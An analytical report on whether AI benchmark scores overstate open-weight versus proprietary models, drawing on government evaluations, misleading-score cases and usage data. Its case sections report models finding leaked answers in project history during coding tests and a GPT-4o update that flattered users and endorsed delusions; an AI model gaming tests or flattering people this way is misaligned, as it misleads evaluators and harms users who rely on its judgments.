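In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, two of them with non-public questions. DeepSeek's own results had put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old, but CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Three months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported a similar result for another open-weight model. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI judged it probably the best open-weight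 model at its release, but similar overall to GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier.

CAISI's two reports allow a rough calculation of the excess drop. Both include SWE-bench Verified and PortBench, a secret test in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. The last column shows how many times lower a model's odds of success are on PortBench than on SWE-bench Verified.

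| Model | Weights | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench | Drop in points | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 75.3% | 41.7% | 33.6 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Proprietary | 73% | 41% | 32 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 73.6% | 43.8% | 29.8 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Proprietary | 87.1% | 60.7% | 26.4 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Proprietary | 79% | 60% | 19 | 2.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Proprietary | 89.6% | 80.1% | 9.5 | 2.1 |
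| GPT-5.5 | Proprietary | 81.0% | 78.0% | 3.0 | 1.2 |

On average, the two open-weight models lose about 32 points and the five proprietary models about 18, so the open-weight models have an excess drop of roughly 14. But drops among the proprietary models range from 3 points to 32, so the result depends largely on which models are compared. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, loses 27 more points than GPT-5.5 but 2 fewer than GPT-5.4 mini, which is also proprietary. Measured in odds, Claude Opus 4.8, another proprietary model, has the largest drop of all.

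The odds are only a rough guide, because PortBench gives partial credit and its scores have margins of error of up to 5.4 points. The two tests also involve different work, so a model can be good at repairing existing Python projects for SWE-bench Verified but poor at translating a whole program for PortBench, even if its developer never saw either test.

CAISI's other results suggest that the type of work matters at least as much as whether the test is public. On five public tests of science and math, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within a point of Claude Opus 4.6 or ahead of it. It trailed by 16 points on PortBench and by 17 on ARC-AGI-2, a non-public set of abstract puzzles. It also trailed by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges that CAISI describes as public, so overfitting to public tests probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. The science and math tests were also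 easier. Most models scored above 90% on four of the five, which leaves little room for a gap.

GLM-5.2 shows the same thing more clearly. On ExploitBench, a public test in which models turn known software flaws into working attacks, it scored 21.4%, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. On SWE-bench Verified, it was 12 points behind Opus 4.8. These public tests were enough to cast doubt on Z.ai's claim, at least under CAISI's test conditions.

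Moonshot's Kimi K3 also did poorly on cyberattacks. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI (2026) reported in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* that it scored 32% on ExploitBench. It never gained full control of a target program in 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in an average of 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

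Estimates of the overall gap vary with the tests. In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) point out that three of the nine benchmarks drive CAISI's result for DeepSeek. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, open models have stayed three to seven months behind since early 2025. Brand and Lambert consider both measures incomplete, and Lambert thinks the true gap is larger than Brand does. For cyber tasks, UK AISI puts GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. A Mozilla report, covered by Tom's Hardware in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, puts the lag at four months. These lags measure ability, and a developer can be behind without having overfitted.

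### Small gaps and reversals

Some newer tests show little difference between open-weight and proprietary models. *GRAPE-Bench* (2026) tests models on questions about videos with poor visibility, such as those filmed in fog or snow. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 87.8%, and the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 85.4%, ahead of the proprietary GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5. If Kimi K3's strength came only from practice on old benchmarks, it should have done much worse here.

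CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025 was mixed in the same way. The model trailed GPT-5 by about 7 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 15 on CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test. But it scored 93.1% on problems from the 2025 Stanford Math Tournament, compared with 91.8% for GPT-5, and beat Claude Opus 4 by 11 points.

Z.ai's figures for its next model, GLM-5.3, show that the gap can depend on the difficulty of the task even when the developer picks the tests. KrASIA reported in *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* that the model scored 84.5% at finding and verifying software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, where models have to build the attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. The second result is fairly credible because Z.ai had no obvious reason to publish it.

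### Other explanations for a gap

**Nationality and funding.** Nearly all the open-weight models in these government evaluations are Chinese, and all the proprietary ones are American. A gap between the groups could therefore come from access to computer chips, staff or data. The main exception is OpenAI's gpt-oss, an American open-weight model. In CAISI's 2025 tests, it solved 42.6% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.2% for Kimi K2 Thinking and 63.0% for GPT-5.

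The comparison is even less informative about revenue, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai also sell access to their models. Z.ai is listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange and earned $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI. Testing the theory would require running several models from developers with advertising or retail income, such as Meta, Google and Alibaba, on both old and new questions.

Larger models generally do better, and the difference may grow on hard tasks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applied standard statistical methods for finding the abilities behind test scores to a large set of results from a public leaderboard of open models. The methods mostly recovered the models' number of parameters. GPT-5.4 mini's large drop on PortBench is consistent with this, since OpenAI sells it as a small model. Proprietary developers don't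 usually publish their models' sizes, so researchers can't easily compare open and proprietary models of equal size.

Developers can train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. The new model may learn to handle the common requests in its training examples without learning to work through long, unfamiliar problems. It would then do well on familiar tests and fall behind on new ones, even if its developer had kept every benchmark question out of the training data. The Decoder suggests that this may explain Kimi K3's cybersecurity results (*Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*).

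The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. The committee has a stake in that conclusion because it also wants to build an American open-weight alternative and penalize illicit extraction. The same explanation would apply to any developer that distills other companies' models, whatever license it uses for its own.

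Companies that host open-weight models sometimes compress them to save money or configure them wrongly, which can lower the models' test scores. CAISI avoided this by downloading the weights and running the models on its own servers. For GLM-5.2, it used a compressed version, which appears to be the one Z.ai serves to customers, and reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests. Poor hosting is therefore unlikely to explain the gaps CAISI found, but it remains a problem for tests that send questions to the cheapest host.

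Test questions are easier to keep secret from the developer of an open-weight model, because the tester can run the model on its own servers. CAISI did this with the open-weight models, but it sent its questions to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. Contracts may forbid a provider to keep or train on such questions, but the questions still leave the tester's servers.

A model's score depends on elicitation, the effort evaluators put into bringing out its ability. When CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends for math problems, GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower. On coding tasks, CAISI gave every model the same simple agent program and a fixed token budget. Brand and Lambert object that models now learn to work inside fuller programs such as Claude Code, so a basic setup underrates them.

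It isn't clear which group this hurts more. Anthropic and OpenAI build such programs around their own models, and a plain setup takes that advantage away. Using the companies' programs for every model would instead put other developers' models at a disadvantage. *kw-bench* (2026) ran a DeepSeek model in OpenAI's Codex and had to override a default that limits unfamiliar models to 272,000 tokens of context, although this model can handle a million. Someone who missed the setting would have underrated the model.

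Differences in setup can also create a gap between a developer's score and an evaluator's. Lambert and Brand (2025) noticed in *Latest open artifacts (#15)* that the scores in CAISI's first report on DeepSeek were close to the company's own on knowledge tests but far from them on SWE-bench Verified. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on that benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, agent program and token budget. So a lower score from CAISI doesn't show that DeepSeek exaggerated.

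**The evaluator's interests.** CAISI's work on Chinese models has an openly national purpose. When it published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, which makes it harder to select unfavorable tests but no harder to design them. It has also published findings that favor the Chinese developers, such as that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

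Commercial evaluators have interests too. OpenAI sells coding models and helped decide which coding benchmark the industry should abandon. The makers of Sage S2.1 Flash chose the rivals and tests in the table that shows near-parity on DeepSWE. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but a result would be closest to neutral if several evaluators with different interests had reproduced it.

### From test scores to real work

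New questions deal with memorization, but they don't establish construct validity, psychologists' term for whether a test measures the ability it is named after. As Kearns puts it, people care whether a model can do math, for example to file their taxes or price their insurance, not how it does on a particular math benchmark. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which an AI model's size influences its abilities, and its abilities then influence its scores, with some error. The statistical model predicted results on tests left out of the analysis better than an existing method that uses abilities extracted from benchmark scores and doesn't treat size separately.

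Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that the benchmark mostly consists of simple bug fixes in familiar open-source projects, all in Python. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can design a new system or work in a company's old, badly documented code, even if the model never saw the questions beforehand.

Code can also pass the automated tests and still be wrong. *SWE-Bench++* cites studies in which a significant share of passing solutions were incorrect or behaved differently from the real fix. Such faulty solutions can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A passes 80% of tasks and model B passes 75%, but a quarter of A's passing solutions are faulty, compared with a tenth of B's. A has then solved 60% of the tasks and B 67.5%. If developers train their models to pass tests, the models trained hardest to do so may well have a higher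 share of faulty solutions among those that pass.

Expert reviewers would catch some of these faults, since they read the code as well as running it. FrontierCode, from the coding-agent company Cognition, tries to apply the same standard with a detailed marking scheme. Code is judged on whether a project could accept it as written, and one serious defect reduces the score to zero. Agents that looked up the solution online also score zero. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, each model's listed score is the average of five attempts at its best-performing effort setting. Different models run in different agent programs, including Cognition's own Devin, so a score partly reflects the program. This is less of a drawback for companies choosing a coding tool, which buy the model and program together, than for researchers comparing developers.

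Outside programming, few tests of professional work cover both kinds of developer. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tests 20 models from ten providers on questions built from companies' annual reports and kept offline until publication. It also compares models with earlier and later training data to check for leaks. Reading an annual report correctly is a useful part of a financial analyst's job, but the analyst also has to decide how to act on it.

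How evaluators grade professional work can determine whether open-weight or proprietary models score higher. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) reexamined a test in which models do the work of a cyber-defense analyst, including searching data and writing rules to detect attacks. On one stage, the benchmark's original scoring gave open-weight models a median of 0.63 and proprietary models 0.43. Under the study's new scoring, the open-weight median stayed at 0.63 and the proprietary median rose to 0.70. The lead also switched on a second stage.

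The best open-weight and best proprietary models were within 0.04 of each other on every new measure, and different models led at different stages. A security team could therefore use an open-weight model for some stages and a proprietary one for others, an option that a single overall ranking would not show.

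## Documented cases of misleading scores

Retesting a model on new questions can show that its score was too high, but it seldom shows what the developer did. A few cases, involving developers of both open-weight and proprietary models, have a public record of what happened, sometimes because the company explained it.

### Llama 4

Meta released two open-weight Llama 4 models, Scout and the larger Maverick, on 5 April 2025. In the announcement, which Willison reproduces, Meta praised Maverick's performance relative to its cost and cited an Arena score of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version". That score put Meta second on Arena, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above OpenAI's GPT-4o.

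People who downloaded Maverick got a different model from the one that ranked second on Arena. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), outside researchers noticed the difference in the small print of Meta's materials, which described the Arena entry as "optimized for conversationality". Willison told The Verge that the second place really impressed him, but the score was worthless to him because he couldn't use the model that earned it.

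Arena objected publicly two days after the release. It published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles and promised to test the downloadable version and tighten its rules. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the model's answers in these battles as long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. With style control on, the experimental model fell from second place to fifth. The downloadable version ranked 32nd on 12 April.

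The fall from 2nd to 32nd probably exaggerates the difference in ability. The Decoder notes that the score differences between many models were marginal, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two other tests gave results that a buyer could not have guessed from the Arena score. On Artificial Analysis' index at the time, the released Maverick scored 49, also ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its clearest weakness was with long documents. It scored 28.1% on a test of story comprehension at 120,000 tokens, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Meta advertised that it could handle a million tokens.

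Meta replied that it experiments with "all types of custom variants", and The Verge found that Meta had not explicitly broken Arena's rules. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* adds that Meta had openly labeled the model experimental, but that many users assumed it matched the public release. Although the label was accurate, Meta had used the experimental model's score as evidence of Maverick's value for money, and anyone who paid to run Maverick would have been running a different model.

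Arena closed this gap slowly. It now requires written confirmation that the tested and released versions of a model are the same, which LMArena's mid-2025 policy did not. If the versions turn out to differ, Arena now removes the model until it can test the public version. A developer can still tune a model to please Arena's voters, as long as it releases that model.

A more serious accusation was that Meta had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, called this "simply not true" and said the company would never do it. Users had also reported uneven quality, which he blamed on hosting services that were still setting up the models.

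Technical problems did affect some early results. Artificial Analysis raised Scout's index score from 36 to 43 after starting to accept multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". Maverick's score rose by only one point. This shows that a model can lose points for how it words its answers, but it doesn't show what was in the training data.

In January 2026 the Financial Times published an interview with Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, who said of Llama 4 that "results were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His remark is the closest thing to an admission from inside the company. It suggests that the substitution went beyond Arena, but it isn't an admission of training on test questions, which is a separate practice.

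LeCun is also an imperfect witness. He had barely been involved with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so his account may be partly secondhand. He was also leaving to start his own company after open disagreements about the direction of Meta's research. His account does, however, fit what Meta had already disclosed in its small print.

**Consequences for Meta.** LeCun said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organization. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and made its cofounder, Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer, according to *Life After Llama*. The misleading score can't explain all of this, because Meta had already delayed Llama 4 several times for falling short of internal expectations, and DeepSeek's success had put the company under pressure. Fortune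 (2026) still mentioned the accusations fifteen months later, in its report on the launch of Muse Spark 1.1.

In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, its first AI model without open weights, as The Decoder noted. Meta's shares rose 6% on the news, Bloomberg reported in *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026). Nothing on record shows that the Llama 4 affair led Meta to withhold the weights, and the company has since returned to releasing some. Nolan (2026) suggests in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* that Meta may be trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of its rivals' models.

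Meta has only partly returned to open weights. In September, it would not say whether it would open the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). In October, it released Muse Spark Open but acknowledged that the model was weaker than the proprietary Muse Wonder, released three days earlier (AiSeek, *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open*, 2026). If a dispute like the one over Maverick arose about Muse Wonder, outsiders could not settle it by downloading the model.

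### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very difficult math problems. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved more than 25% of them. Earlier models had solved less than 2%. On the same day, Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. A month later, a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, revealed that many of the mathematicians who had written the problems did not know OpenAI was involved. Fortune (2025) identifies the post's author as a contractor for Epoch AI.

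Epoch AI then described the arrangement in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the solutions for all but a planned set of 50. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch AI had also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's funding, which it received only shortly before the o3 announcement.

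Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologized for the secrecy. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and its employees had publicly described FrontierMath as "strongly held out". Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, thought the score was genuine but said the institute couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test. The 50 problems with withheld solutions were not ready in January, so they could not have been used to check the December result.

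Several people who replied to the post argued that a promise not to train on the problems did not address the main risk. A developer with the solutions can test many versions of a model and keep the one that scores best, which is called best-of-N selection. OpenAI's competitors could not use the test in the same way. There is no evidence that OpenAI selected models this way, and outsiders have no practical way to find out.

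When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got a score of about 10%, BusinessGhana reports. The previous December, OpenAI had announced a score of 25%, which its research chief, Mark Chen, said came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model did far more computation per problem than usual. OpenAI had also published a lower score then, close to Epoch AI's. Epoch AI also used an updated set of problems, so its 10% isn't strictly comparable with the 25%.

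Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had adjusted the released model to be faster, cheaper and "more useful in general", according to Candid.Technology. If so, OpenAI accepted a lower test score to make the model more useful. But it had already received four months of publicity from the higher score.

### xAI's Grok 3 charts

In February 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a chart in which two versions of its proprietary Grok 3 beat OpenAI's o3-mini-high on AIME 2025, an American math competition with 30 questions. Grok 3 scored 93.3% and the smaller Grok 3 mini 90.8%. According to Data Phoenix, both results used a method called cons@64, in which the model tries each question 64 times and submits its most common answer. Without it, Grok 3 scored 77.3%, a difference of almost five questions.

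Taking the most common answer from repeated tries helps because a model's correct answers are the same, while its mistakes often differ. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of getting a particular question right on one try. With 64 tries, the correct answer wins a majority about 93% of the time, and the chance of getting the point is even higher if the wrong answers vary. This is a legitimate way to use a model, but it takes about 64 times as much computing, and someone who types a question into a chatbot normally gets one try.

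OpenAI employees pointed out that xAI had left out o3-mini-high's own cons@64 score (Analytics Insight's *Is xAI’s Grok 3 Claim Under Fire?*). Both versions of Grok 3 scored below o3-mini-high when each model had a single try, though xAI was advertising Grok 3 as the "world's smartest AI".

Igor Babuschkin of xAI replied that OpenAI had also published misleading charts. Tech Edition notes that OpenAI's charts had mainly compared its own models with each other. The distinction is fair because a mismatched comparison does more harm when it makes a competitor look worse. An independent researcher later drew a chart that included nearly every model's cons@64 score.

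xAI has not always presented its results this way. Its table for Grok 4.6 in August 2026 had a competitor in first place on seven of ten benchmarks, according to Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest*.

### Answers left in the test files

In two cases from 2026, models found the answers during a coding test. Such tests usually give the model a copy of a software project from before a bug was fixed. If the copy includes the project's full history, the model can look up the later fix.

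This happened with IQuest-Coder-V1, an open-weight programming model. IQuestLab first reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, then corrected it to 76.2%. AiCybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1* traces the error to outdated test software that had left the future changes in place. The correction moved the model from ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had 77.2%, to just behind it. IQuestLab had published records of the model's attempts, so outsiders could work out what had gone wrong. The error was probably an oversight, because a developer that wanted to deceive people would have been unlikely to publish those records.

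Anthropic's proprietary Claude Opus did the same thing in tests examined by Datacurve, the startup behind DeepSWE. Mentat reports that nearly a fifth of one Opus version's passes came from reading the finished fix in the project's history, and that OpenAI's models did not do this. Datacurve sells coding data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that existing tests are flawed. Its own testing had a similar leak, which let models see the tests their code had to pass.

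In both cases the evaluator's mistake made the inflated score possible, and neither case shows that a developer intended to mislead. The scores would still have misled a buyer, because a model that is good at finding leaked answers will have none to find for a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

### The GPT-4o update

A developer can also harm its product by relying too much on the approval of its own users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it too flattering. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that the model praised almost any idea and supported delusions and destructive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

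OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the causes in unusual detail. In one stage of training, a model writes answers and receives rewards for the better ones. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check.

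The update also scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, none of which specifically measured flattery. The small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched it. The company later described this decision as "the wrong call".

Those trials collect ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, much the same evidence that Arena and OpenRouter publish. OpenAI earns its money from people who use its models, which in the simple economic model gives it a strong reason to make them useful. But a company can respond only to the usefulness it can measure, and these users' first impressions were a poor measure. OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

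However, OpenAI's dependence on its users may have helped to correct the mistake. By Sunday, 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. It began restoring the previous version the next day. It also promised to treat behavioral problems, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a launch even when user trials look good.

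### Comparing the cases

| Case | What was misleading | Who found it | How fast | Known cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick (open) | Score came from a different version | Outside researchers, then Arena | Within two days | Lasting damage to reputation; contributed to a reorganization |
| FrontierMath (proprietary) | OpenAI's funding and access to solutions | A contractor | About a month after the o3 score | Criticism; Epoch AI made the apology |
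| o3 (proprietary) | Best-known score needed extra computing | Epoch AI | Four months, but days after release | Criticism |
| Grok 3 (proprietary) | Rival's comparable score left out | OpenAI employees | Soon after publication | Criticism |
| IQuest-Coder-V1 (open) | Model could look up answers | Outside programmers | Soon after release | Score lowered by 5.2 points |
| GPT-4o update (proprietary) | No published score; user trials hid a fault | Users and OpenAI | Two to three days | Withdrawal and new launch rules |

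In the Llama 4, o3 and Grok 3 cases, each company publicized a score from a version or setting that ordinary users would not get, and each disclosed this somewhere. Meta gets most of its money from advertising, while OpenAI and xAI sell access to their models, so the practice isn't confined to one revenue model.

The consequences for developers varied more than their conduct did. Meta appears to have suffered the most, though it is hard to separate the harm from its misleading score from the harm of releasing a disappointing model. The FrontierMath controversy had no visible effect on OpenAI's business, and OpenAI had already commissioned a further set of harder problems from Epoch AI. If a misleading score brings a developer months of publicity and a week of criticism, the threat of exposure won't deter it much.

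### Why counting cases doesn't work

Misleading scores are generally easier to expose when a model's weights are open, so the group with more known cases isn't necessarily less honest. Arena could test the downloadable version of Maverick without Meta's help, and anyone can still repeat the comparison with the same file. The version of o3 that scored 25% ran only inside OpenAI, so Epoch AI could test only its successor.

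The number of known cases is the number of misleading scores multiplied by the chance of exposure, and nobody knows either figure for real developers. If developers of open-weight models published 10 misleading scores in a year and outsiders exposed half of them, the public would hear of five. If developers of proprietary models published 20 and outsiders exposed a tenth, the public would hear of two. The open-weight developers would then appear more than twice as bad, even though they published half as many misleading scores.

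Public attention can increase the number of documented cases involving closed models. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, and users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days without seeing its weights. A little-known open-weight model may keep an inflated score for years because nobody checks it. Rivals and insiders also expose cases unrelated to weights, as OpenAI employees did with Grok 3 and a contractor did with FrontierMath.

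A fair comparison would start with a random sample of model releases rather than a list of scandals. Researchers would check every advertised score in the same way, recording whether customers could use the version that earned it and whether competing models had the same number of tries. They could include proprietary models only if the developers kept the tested versions available.

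## What usage and spending data show

People who pay for a model learn things that no ranking measures, such as how much of its work they have to redo. If benchmarks or votes overstate how useful some models are, customers should eventually switch to others, and usage and spending data might show this. The best public data come from platforms that pass requests on to many developers' models. In 2025, customers of the largest such platform, OpenRouter, used open-weight models far less than the models' prices and scores would suggest. By mid-2026, open-weight models accounted for most of OpenRouter's traffic, but probably still for a much smaller share of spending.

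### High scores, few customers

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) compared benchmark scores with usage on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Proprietary models processed about 80% of the tokens and earned 96% of the revenue. In the week of 14 September, Anthropic's models brought in $2.7 million through the platform, while DeepSeek's, the highest-earning open-weight models, brought in $76,000.

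Price doesn't explain the difference, because open-weight models cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens that summer, compared with $1.86 for proprietary models. Sixteen companies competed to host DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5.

The open-weight models scored almost as well as the proprietary ones. On GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions, their average score was 90% of the proprietary average, with each model weighted by its usage. On three other measures, including Arena scores, the figure was between 83% and 97%. The best open-weight models were catching up faster, taking an average of 27 weeks to match the best proprietary score on GPQA in early 2024 and 13 weeks a year later.

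These percentages make the gap look smaller than it is. If proprietary models answer 80% of GPQA questions correctly, a model that scores 90% as high answers 72% correctly and gets 40% more questions wrong. On Arena, a percentage means very little because the scale has no true zero. If the better model scores about 1,400 points, a model that scores 97% as high is about 40 points behind, and the better model would win about 56% of their battles.

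Nagle and Yue also estimated how usage differs between open-weight and proprietary models with the same price and scores:

log(tokens) = β_P log(price) + β_B (benchmark scores) + β_O (open) + error

Because the regression predicts the logarithm of usage, a β_O of −1 multiplies usage by e⁻¹, or about 0.37. Nagle and Yue's estimates ranged from about −1.0 to −2.1, so open-weight models had 63–88% less usage than comparable proprietary ones. The estimates were not statistically significant in versions that let the relationship between benchmark scores and usage differ between the two groups. Nagle and Yue describe the result as a correlation because reputation, reliability and software tools also affect usage.

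OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had far more usage than Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 235B, even though Qwen scored higher on GPQA (75% versus 67%) and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Qwen also cost less, at $0.18 per million tokens compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1.

Nagle and Yue simulated moving all usage of proprietary models to open-weight models wherever a cheaper, higher-scoring one was available. This would have cut spending on OpenRouter by 57–80%, depending on the benchmark and how they chose the replacement. At the median cut of 71%, users in a market estimated at $35.1 billion would have saved $24.8 billion in 2025.

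That last figure is very uncertain. Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter carried only about 0.3–1.1% of the market, and they call it "a very strong assumption" that the rest behaves the same way. They argue that the neglect of open-weight models is probably greater than their data show, because OpenRouter attracts people who like to try alternatives. But their data also leave out companies that run open-weight models on their own computers. Nagle has a professional interest in the subject, as he is also chief economist at the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

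### Overlooked or overrated?

One explanation is that buyers overlook good open-weight models. Nagle and Yue suggest that many customers don't keep up with new releases or prefer to buy from a well-known company. In *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, an interview with Eastwood, Nagle says some companies also wrongly fear that using an open model will make their private data public, although they can run it on their own servers.

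The simulation offers some support for this. Nagle and Yue note that customers could have achieved part of the savings by switching to newer proprietary models that were both better and cheaper. Customers who miss those models are probably not paying much attention to the market, regardless of their views on open weights.

The other explanation is that benchmarks overstate how capable open-weight models are. Some of these models' scores drop more than those of proprietary models on unseen questions, though the size of the drop varies widely. The benchmarks may also test different work from what people use the models for. Two of the heavily used models that Nagle and Yue count as worse value, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were bought mainly for programming. LiveCodeBench uses problems from programming contests, and a model can be good at those without being good at finding a bug among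 thousands of files.

A modest difference in reliability can outweigh a large difference in price. Suppose a proprietary model costs $2.00 per job and gets 90% of jobs right, while an open-weight model costs $0.25 and gets 70% right. If each failure wastes $10 of an employee's time, the average cost per job, including failures, is $3.00 for the proprietary model and $3.25 for the open-weight one. If a failure wastes only $1, the averages are $2.10 and $0.55. The two models cost the same when a failure wastes $8.75. A customer could therefore sensibly use the expensive model in one department and the cheap one in another.

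Switching models also takes work, because companies write their instructions and software to suit a particular model and would have to retest all of it with a new one. A buyer who knows that an open-weight model is better value might therefore still reasonably keep the old one for a while.

An experiment could separate these explanations. A company would randomly assign each job to its usual proprietary model or to a cheaper open-weight model with higher benchmark scores, without telling the staff who use the results. It would record how many results they accepted, how long they spent on corrections and what each finished job cost. If the open-weight model did as well, buyers have been overlooking it. If its results needed much more correction, the benchmarks overstated its usefulness. A platform could also tell a random half of its customers about the cheaper model and see how many tried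 it and how many were still using it months later.

### What people used the models for

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) helps a little with the second of these tests. It analyzes 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, mostly from the year to November 2025. OpenRouter produced the study with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in both OpenRouter and Arena. The researchers could see which models people used, when and at what price, but not what they wrote. They sorted requests by subject using an automatic classifier's labels for about 0.25% of prompts.

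Open-weight models accounted for about a third of all tokens by late 2025. About 52% of their tokens were used for role-play, such as interactive stories and conversations with fictional characters, and another 15–20% for programming. Aubakirova and colleagues think role-players choose open-weight models partly because these models have fewer content filters. By contrast, programming and technology made up more than 80% of the usage of Anthropic's Claude models.

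Role-play made up a large part of open-weight usage in 2025, but none of the benchmarks in Nagle and Yue's comparison tests it. That part of usage therefore reflected qualities that the benchmark scores don't measure. Two models with equal token counts may also have been used for very different tasks.

Aubakirova and colleagues also tracked how many of a model's new users came back in later months. About 40% of those who started using Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still active five months later. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick kept no lasting group of users, even though a customized version had ranked second on Arena that April. In this case, usage was a better guide to the model's usefulness than the ranking.

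But low retention isn't always a sign of a poor model. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the same pattern as Maverick, yet it was among the most heavily used models on the platform. Some DeepSeek users left and then returned, possibly because they had tried the alternatives and found them worse or more expensive. High retention is ambiguous too, since customers may stay because switching is too much trouble.

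Across all models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more usage. Aubakirova and colleagues conclude that demand depends only weakly on price. But they compared different models and did not track how usage responded when one model's price changed. Better models usually cost more, so differences in quality may hide much of the effect of price.

### The reversal in 2026

On OpenRouter, proprietary models still led by 60 to 40 in March 2026, according to *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026), which tracks the ten largest developers. By mid-June, open-weight models led by the same margin. The venture investor Tunguz calculated an open-weight share of 69.1% from a snapshot taken around the same time.

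Vercel, which runs a similar service called AI Gateway, saw the same change a little later. Its *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) covers June, and its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers July. The August figure comes from Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

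| Period | Platform | Open-weight share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
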